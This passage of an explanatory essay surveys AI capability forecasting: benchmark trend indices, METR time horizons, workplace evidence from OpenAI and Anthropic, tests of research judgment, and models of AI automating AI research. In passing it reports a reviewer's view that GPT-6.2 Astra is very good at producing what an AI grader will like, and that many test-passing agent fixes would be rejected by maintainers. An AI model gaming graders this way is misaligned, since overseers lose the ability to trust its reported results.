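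WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that developers have not concentrated on in reinforcement learning. There was also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

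The three measures that sped up draw mostly on programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on these subjects, and a program can check the answers, as reinforcement learning requires. Few benchmarks in other subjects cover enough generations of models to reveal a change of pace, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI has also sped up at, for example, legal advice. WeirdML is also a programming test, so checkable answers do not seem to be enough to speed up progress, which may depend on whether developers train for that kind of task.

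### Predicting a score from compute or a date

The same framework gives a way to forecast from compute. Ho and colleagues assume that

*C* = *k* · ln(*F*) + *b*

where *F* is training compute and *b* rises as algorithms improve. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units, or 9 index points. Better algorithms added another 0.30 units a year, equivalent to a sixfold saving in compute.

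If training compute grows fivefold a year, it contributes 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units. With 0.30 from algorithms, the total is 0.57, close to the observed 0.55. The researchers calculated *b* from the growth that compute left unexplained, so this match doesn't test the formula. The formula is more useful for estimating the effect of a slowdown. If compute grew only 3.6-fold a year, ability would rise by 0.51 units instead of 0.57. But *k* ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families, and the estimated efficiency gain ranged from 1 to 50 times a year. The Llama models also predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning.

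Companies have mostly stopped publishing their training compute, so forecasters often use a model's release date instead, which reflects both more compute and better algorithms. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting a benchmark score from compute or release date. Two predict the score directly with an S-curve. The other four use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-curve to convert that measure into a score. One general measure is the first principal component, a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The other is a chess-style Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers.

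The intermediate step lets forecasters use more data. They can estimate how fast the frontier moves only from the few models at the frontier, but they can use every model to estimate which benchmark score goes with a given ability.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by date and used earlier groups to predict later ones. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points:

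| Intermediate measure | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using an intermediate measure helped in three out of four cases, but forecasting from compute through the Arena rating was the worst method. Each error estimate is based on a handful of frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the results show little about accuracy a year ahead.

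For their actual forecasts, the researchers used release date and Arena rating because nearly every frontier model had both. They forecast January 2026 scores on three agent benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, they expected 54% from a model with simple tools and 87% from the best setup. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they expected 55% and 66% for the same two setups. On RE-Bench, which covers machine learning research, they expected 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

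One SWE-bench forecast was too high and the other too low. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That was among the highest results at the time, but six points below the forecast for the best setup. In the benchmark's own minimal setup, the same model fixed about 74% of the bugs, 20 points more than the forecast for simple tools. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they had fitted the curves almost entirely to models from before reasoning training. That is consistent with the larger miss, since reasoning models can do much of the work that used to require elaborate setups. The smaller miss may have come from the S-curve, which approaches 100% even if faulty tasks make a perfect score impossible.

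### Why some abilities seem to appear suddenly

Training loss falls smoothly as compute grows, yet some benchmark scores stay near zero for years and then jump. All-or-nothing scoring is part of the reason, and it may also have exaggerated the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. If an answer counts only when all 50 of its tokens are right, a model that gets each token right 90% of the time passes 0.5% of the time. At 95% it passes about 8% of the time, and at 99% about 61%. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores that jumped under one scoring rule rose smoothly under another.

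A forecaster could have predicted this jump from the accuracy on each token, but not from training loss, which is an average over all kinds of text. A model can lower its loss by getting better at ordinary prose while hardly improving at long multiplication. Multiplication is also such a small part of the text that a large improvement at it would barely change the average.

Early benchmark scores are not much help either. Suppose a model with an ability of 1 gets 1 question right on a hard test of 100, and a model with an ability of 2 gets 2 right. The formula puts the test's difficulty (the ability needed to score 50%) at about 7.5. If the second model had got one more question right, the difficulty would be about 5.1. At 0.55 units a year, that one question changes the forecast by more than four years. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably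 too high, for the related reason that few models do well on them yet.

### Does a capability scale have equal intervals?

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. Lewis objected to this claim in August 2026, building on his comparison with thermometers. The equal spacing comes from the logistic curve, which on every benchmark treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. Without assuming that all benchmarks follow the same curve, forecasters can tell from the scores which of two models is better but not by how much.

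Lewis also notes that "linear" and "exponential" growth can describe the same progress. The index rises in a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially, and each can be converted into the other. If hours measured ability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about twelve) would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. In that case, steady improvement in the models would produce exponential growth in the time horizon.

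Lewis offers a more specific explanation of the 2024 acceleration. Benchmarks introduced since then separate models about 1.5 times more sharply than older ones, and many of them test reasoning. METR's tasks likewise switch from very short actions to longer projects at about the level that frontier models were passing in 2024. Steady progress could look like acceleration on both measures as models moved onto the steeper tests. WeirdML, a single test with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration, which fits this explanation. Lewis considers the evidence far from conclusive.

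Some of the evidence for a change in 2024 depends only on the order of models' scores, so it does not require the index to have equal intervals. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on the index in September 2024, and no model without reasoning training passed it until GPT-4.5, more than five months later. A different mix of benchmarks could change that order, though, and the two models' scores are close enough for measurement error to matter.

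This objection doesn't apply to forecasts of something with its own units, such as the share of SWE-bench bugs a model will fix by a given month, or the date when a model will complete half of METR's month-long tasks. A forecast that the index will reach 180 is still valid as a prediction about the index. But claims about AI capability in general, whether that it is growing exponentially or that it is slowing down, have no clear meaning until someone specifies the measure.

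### Abilities that no trend line includes

Erdil (2025) makes a different objection in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an article published by Epoch AI. Extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal standard, but it leaves out tasks AI cannot do at all. Erdil's example is a 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering. Someone who extended the trends of 2016 would have predicted improvements in the listed skills and missed the skills that mattered most by 2025.

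Erdil forecasts abilities that don't exist yet by reasoning from the human brain. A brain doing roughly 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second for a billion seconds, or about 30 years, uses 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to learn what an adult knows. Frontier training runs passed that figure around 2023, so the main thing missing must be a better learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10<sup>45</sup> calculations, and AI developers had used between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> in total. Erdil assumes that each tenfold increase from the developers' total to evolution's is equally likely to be the one that produces the algorithm. A thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 steps, which gives a chance of up to 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the reasoning and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

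The calculation is more useful as an argument against confident pessimism than as an estimate. Its upper limit is a physical bound that evolution probably didn't come close to reaching, and a lower limit would raise the probability. Erdil himself thinks the true chance is significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more compute.

His objection does little to weaken short-term forecasts. Predicting next year's SWE-bench score or the next few points on the index requires only that models keep improving at things they already do in part. The objection is much more damaging to forecasts that treat the tasks today's models can handle as a limit on what AI will do in ten years. The index cannot help with these long-range forecasts, because a benchmark on which every model scores zero contributes almost nothing to it. Scores on the index could rise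 by 14 points a year for several years without indicating when a model will first pass such a test.

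## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

GPT-6 Astra completes about half of the METR tasks that take a person a working week, but a manager who gave it an employee's job for a week would probably be disappointed. METR's tasks mostly come with full instructions and a program that scores the result, whereas an employee has to find out what the boss wants, work around colleagues, and notice mistakes that no test will catch. If test scores rise much faster than usefulness at this kind of work, forecasters who extrapolate from the scores will expect automation too early.

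### The case against METR's tasks

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time horizon gives us almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR acknowledges many of the facts behind this argument. In its original study, no task involved working or competing with other agents. Few tasks limited the agent's resources or punished a single mistake, and the surroundings typically changed only when the agent changed them. By contrast, when an engineer adds a payment page to a shop's website, colleagues are editing the same code, the page has to load quickly on an old phone, and one mistake can charge a thousand customers twice.

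METR rated its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result. But the best model at the time had a time horizon of only about 50 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress was much slower on the messier tasks.

Witkin's criticism of the human times is more damaging. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks, paid them by the hour, and based each task's time on an average of about three successful attempts. Only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so the others had a financial reason to take their time. The recruits were also new to the material. On problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders. If the same ratio held for every task,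 Astra's 40 hours would be 2 to 8 hours for an insider.

Witkin rejects the usual reply that such errors affect every model alike and leave the growth rate unchanged. Expertise may save far more time on long tasks than on very short ones, so correcting for it would make the trend less steep. A harsh version of this correction would leave GPT-4's horizon from March 2023 at 3.5 minutes and divide only Astra's 40 hours by 5 to 18. The horizon would then have doubled every six to eight months, instead of every four and a half. The forecast date for AI to handle tasks that take an insider a working month would move back by roughly two to four years, from spring 2027 to between late 2028 and late 2030. Even if Witkin is right about the human times, the growth is still exponential.

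Automatic scoring can also accept work that people would reject. SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 fixes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, because they broke other code, were badly written, or did not solve the problem.

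Reviewers can be inconsistent, and these four accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. After METR adjusted for this, the agents' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their test scores. It also rose nearly 10 points a year more slowly than the scores did, though METR considers that estimate shaky. Unlike human programmers, the agents could not respond to reviewers' comments, so some rejected fixes may have needed only a small correction.

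### Results from inside OpenAI

OpenAI published data on how its agents handle its researchers' everyday work in a November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

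Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving finished models. Monitoring is probably easier because many faults show up as numbers outside their normal range. Code for serving models must be fast as well as correct, and must fit into a large existing system.

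An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, published in September, describes how OpenAI judged success. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each attempt had succeeded, and sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out attempts with an uncertain outcome. If 20 of every 100 attempts were uncertain and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison.

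Researchers also choose what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that a change in their choices could explain part of the improvement. Suppose agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving-code tasks. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the delegated work, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. But researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some real progress. People also tend not to delegate tasks they expect agents to fail, so 46% is probably higher than the success rate would be across all of OpenAI's research work.

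Some evidence of usefulness doesn't depend on the classifier. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined, and they apparently didn't move to another channel run by people. So agents have taken over some work that colleagues used to do, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

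The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, even though these agents fail more than half the time at tasks of a few hours. Agents that fail this often can still be useful because a researcher can run several at once and throw away the failures, as long as checking the results takes less time than doing the work.

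### Are test horizons and workplace horizons comparable?

Naam argues that data of this kind contradict the best-known forecasts. Naam finds that benchmark extrapolations at 80% success are 33 and 41 times higher than the data from OpenAI and Google, and that the figures in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, are 111 and 114 times too high by the same standard. For the best models on September 1, Naam's reconstruction from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so that estimate must be about 12 minutes.

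A rough check is to fit METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points is crude, especially when extended to tasks as short as 16 minutes, but the result is close to Naam's 12 minutes. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. If that is right, agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. Naam likewise finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

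One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, the source of the benchmark estimates, may not be the ideal measure. This objection somewhat weakens the case for the largest ratio. METR put Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours, and 80% horizons are usually about a fifth as long, which gives an 80% horizon of about 8 hours instead of 26.7. That is still about 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

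Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam demands evidence for this, since Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic does report that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August. The Rundown AI explains that "led" means Claude did most of a task under human supervision, whereas OpenAI measures success without help. Public test scores suggest only a small lead. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 was 5 points above GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index, a difference equivalent to about one doubling of the horizon.

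The remaining objection is that some tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix code it has no permission to change, or to find an effect that isn't in the data. Such tasks cap the success rate, however good the agent is. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks in each group were impossible, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 33 minutes on the rest. That would explain only a factor of two in the 33-fold difference.

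How each organization counts human time could matter more. METR timed outsiders, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who already knows the code. If so, the difference could be a factor of 5 to 18, the range METR found for its own engineers, which would shrink the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. OpenAI's measure also counts an attempt as a failure if the agent needed any help, even one short answer from a person.

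The two quantities are therefore too different for Naam's ratio to measure METR's error. But Naam is right that a company can't use METR's number to decide how long a task it can safely hand to an agent. The slow growth at 80% is harder to dismiss than the gap, because a constant difference in how people count hours would not change the growth rate.

Direct trials of office work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard the organization sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

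### Judgment without an answer key

Developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to teach a model to choose a research direction, because success is hard to define and may take months to show. METR included tasks of this kind in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its employees considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The first test is a poor measure of the rate of progress, though, because a model's designs could improve from hopeless to nearly usable and still score zero.

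In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured judgment on a scale that can show smaller gains. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, then recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. A model must predict which proposal that researcher preferred.

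Other researchers' scores agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fable's score is weak evidence of skill, because with only 92 pairs, the best of 19 models guessing at random would be expected to score about 60%. But Fable improved from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning, which suggests it was doing more than guessing.

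Some of the errors seemed unrelated to research judgment. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, scores rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. Better prompts might therefore close part of the gap without improving the models.

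The human benchmark has problems too. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so experts also find most of these choices hard. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models used little text and could not search the web. No one knows which proposals would have led to good research. The test measures agreement with a small group of experts, which is useful for replacing their feedback but may not identify the best ideas.

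Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it, although all three are far better than their predecessors at mathematics and software. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the results don't show that judgment is getting worse, but they give no sign that it improves along with test scores.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 real machine learning proposals instead of AI-written ones. When asked whether the proposed methods were sound, 12 frontier models were persistently too optimistic. An agent that approves unsound methods will waste computing time on them, even if it writes good code.

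Some of the evidence is positive. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticized the agents' research judgment. Contributing ideas is easier than exercising judgment in one respect, because a person can discard an agent's bad suggestions and keep one good one.

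Training against automatic graders might even make some kinds of judgment worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants. It also seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like. This is one reviewer's impression, though it matches most of the user feedback he gathered.

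### What programmers produce with AI

Studies of programmers avoid some of these difficulties because they measure output rather than success on separate tasks. In the best-known early trial, which METR ran in the first half of 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes the trial, which covered 16 developers and 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%.

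Models at the time could already pass about half of METR's hour-long tests. People who know a project well have less to gain from an AI tool that lacks that knowledge, and they lose time checking and correcting its work. Later surveys in which people say how much they value AI, such as OpenAI's, could be wrong in the same way as the developers' belief.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggests that newer tools had reversed the slowdown. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though the uncertainty in both estimates included no effect at all. Many developers didn't want to work without AI, and some kept tasks out of the trial because they especially wanted to use AI for them. That removed the cases where AI helped most, so the true saving was probably larger, and the 2025 result is a poor guide to the tools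 of late 2026.

Later studies cover many more people but do not assign AI at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was not obviously defective. But developers who have to meet a target can split their work into smaller changes, and people may not bother to reverse a useless change.

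Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest includes reviewing the code, testing it with users and deciding what is worth building. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, a release takes 64% + 36%/2.8, or about 77%, of its former time, so a team can make about 30% more releases.

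If that explanation is right, even instant coding would let the same team make only 56% more releases, unless AI also took over the other work. A forecast of AI's effect on software therefore needs an estimate of progress in review and decision-making, where the evidence of progress is weakest.

### What a trend in test scores supports

For work that can be checked automatically and reliably, a benchmark trend is good evidence of the direction of progress and fair evidence of its speed. The 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's data was far shorter than METR's, but it grew at roughly the pace METR measures. It is reasonable to forecast that agents will soon complete much longer software projects if someone writes an exact specification and good tests. Predicting how much of a programmer's job agents will do requires data from the workplace in question on how often they succeed, how much human help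 they need and how long their work takes to check.

For work without such a check, the trend shows only that improvement is plausible, since a better model can read more material, run more analyses and make fewer factual errors. But about a year of rapid progress in mathematics and software brought little measurable improvement in choosing between research proposals, so forecasters can't assume that judgment improves at the same rate. They need repeated measurements of judgment itself, and so far they have only a few, with wide margins of error. These poor scores also don't show that judgment will stay poor, since developers may find a way to train it.

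Trends in checkable tasks are a better guide to how quickly AI will become able to attack computer systems than to how quickly it will become able to direct safety research. An attempt to break into a computer system either works or fails, so a model can get clear feedback and try again, whereas deciding which safety research to pursue gives no such feedback.

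## What happens to forecasts if AI speeds up AI research?

Some of the work of building AI gives quick feedback, such as whether a change to a training recipe lowers a model's loss. If AI systems take over such work, they help build their successors, and a forecaster who extends the old trend may be assuming a pace that no longer holds. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. AI already does much of the second step, since by early 2026 it was writing half of the new code at Google. How much this speeds up progress depends on the other steps and on whether the gains feed back into further research strongly enough.

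### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. A simple equation for its growth is

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *R* / *A*<sup>δ</sup>

Here *R* is research output, *c* is a constant, and δ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If δ is 0.5, each doubling of *A* makes the next one about 1.4 times as hard. While people do the research, *R* rises mainly because companies hire more of them and buy more chips. If AI does all of it, *R* also rises with *A*, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones. With *R* = *A*<sup>ρ</sup>, the equation becomes

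growth rate of *A* = *c* · *A*<sup>ρ − δ</sup>

Growth accelerates if ρ is larger than δ, because each improvement then adds more to research output than to the difficulty of the next improvement. If ρ is smaller, growth slows. If the two are equal, *A* keeps doubling at a steady rate.

Suppose that ρ is 1, so software that is twice as efficient produces twice as much research, and that the first doubling takes eight months, roughly the pace of a threefold gain each year. The table shows how long each later doubling takes, in months:

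| Doubling | Ideas get harder slowly (δ = 0.5) | Ideas get harder quickly (δ = 1.5) | δ = 0.5, but with a fixed supply of computing for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 5.7 | 11.3 | 8.6 |
| Third | 4 | 16 | 9.2 |
| Fourth | 2.8 | 22.6 | 9.8 |
| Fifth | 2 | 32 | 10.6 |
| All five | 22 | 90 | 46 |

In the accelerating case, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 27 months. The formula must therefore fail at some point, but software could improve enormously before then. In the fading case, progress slows down even though AI does all the research, so full automation alone doesn't guarantee an explosion.

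The last column adds experiments, which need chips as well as researchers. Economists often combine two such inputs like this:

*R* = *L*<sup>α</sup> · *K*<sup>1 − α</sup>

*L* is research labor and *K* is the computing available for experiments. If α is 0.4, ten times more labor produces only about 2.5 times more research. When AI supplies the labor and *K* stays fixed, *R* grows as *A*<sup>0.4</sup>. This is too slow to offset a δ of 0.5, so growth slows in the case where it would otherwise have been explosive.

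A little extra computing would reverse this. In the example, 12% more computing for experiments per doubling of *A* would keep the pace constant. If the supply grew fourfold a year, the doublings would gradually shorten to a minimum of about a month, because the supply would grow less during each shorter doubling. A shortage of chips would slow such a loop much more than a shortage of researchers would.

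A developer can also get more out of its experiments by choosing better ones, a skill AI forecasters call research taste. Chan and colleagues cite an early study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. This seems to conflict with the near-chance scores on TASTE, the test with pairs of safety proposals, though a benchmark result is a much clearer thing to predict than an expert's opinion of a proposal.

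### From biological anchors to the AI Futures Model

Most compute-based forecasts derive from Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a system comparable to the human brain, then projected when better algorithms and larger budgets would make that much effective compute available. Her median date for AGI was 2050. Tom Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model kept the brain-based target and added the feedback loop, in which AI takes over more research tasks as effective compute grows. Its forecast for AGI was originally 2040, and with newer data it is the late 2020s or early 2030s.

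The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, launched its AI Futures Model around the start of 2026. It replaces the brain with trends in what AI systems can already do. Its main milestones are:

- **Automated Coder:** a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
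- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI equals or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work.
- **Superintelligence:** AI exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

The model's inputs include growth in computing and human research staff, how fast AI writes code, and AI's research taste. The model first calculates when AI automates coding, which makes experiments quicker to set up. It then calculates how long AI's research taste takes to match that of the top human researchers, and finally how fast AI improves itself without them. The forecasters run the model many times with different values to get a range of dates. Some of the values come from data, but the rest are intuitive guesses.

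At first, the forecasters predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon trend. They had to guess what horizon the milestone required, and a little evidence could change that guess a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the predicted date about six months earlier.

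Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, switched in August to a preferred measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the part above 1. If the uplift is *U* now, and *U* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the time until the Automated Coder arrives is

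*d* · log<sub>2</sub>((*U*<sub>AC</sub> − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. *U* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody has measured well. With the other guesses unchanged, starting from 1.2, near the top of the range in METR's February trial, gives May 2029, while a doubling time of 3.5 months, estimated from surveys of Anthropic's staff, gives late 2027.

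The full model also includes feedback from AI research and gives earlier dates than this formula. In August, the forecasters added a delay for training a new model before a better algorithm takes effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. They also tried a third starting point, AI companies' revenue, and found that all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. They found this mildly encouraging, but the agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be, because each forecaster's own guesses went into all three methods.

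The median dates for the Automated Coder moved earlier during the year:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August ranges were very wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come by June 2027 and another 10% that it would come after October 2070.

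### What METR found at Anthropic

Estimates of uplift come largely from asking employees how much AI helps them, so METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was unusual because it drew on internal records. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

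The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

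This result depends considerably on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Adding the internal models makes that explanation hard to defend, and the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who see only the public models would have less reason to think the trend had changed.

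Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. METR estimated a speedup of 1.4 times from all developers' models, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. That would exaggerate its later growth. Bot Mutiny gives METR's alternative explanation, that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

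Public scores from Epoch AI look closer to the lower figure. The best score rose 24 points in the 15 months from GPT-5 (August 2025) to Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026), or about 19 points a year. That is 1.4 times the trend since 2024, which is 14 points a year. But two models are a poor basis for a growth rate, and Fable 5.2 was at the very top of the range Epoch AI had forecast.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on this point, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but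 now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters a great deal for the feedback loop, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

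The redactions also hid a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. Brinsa recounts that in August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. In its private report, the company gave a central estimate just below twofold and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

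### From twice as fast to 1.7

AI research acceleration is how many times faster progress runs because AI does part of the research. Calculating it from METR's figures requires separating AI's contribution from the rest. Because speedups from different causes multiply, a natural method is to give AI 80% of the logarithm of the total speedup. If the total is 2, AI's contribution is 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.74, and everything else contributes 2<sup>0.2</sup>, or 1.15. Giving AI 80% of the additional pace instead yields 1.8. If the total is 1.9, the two methods give 1.67 and 1.72. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.7.

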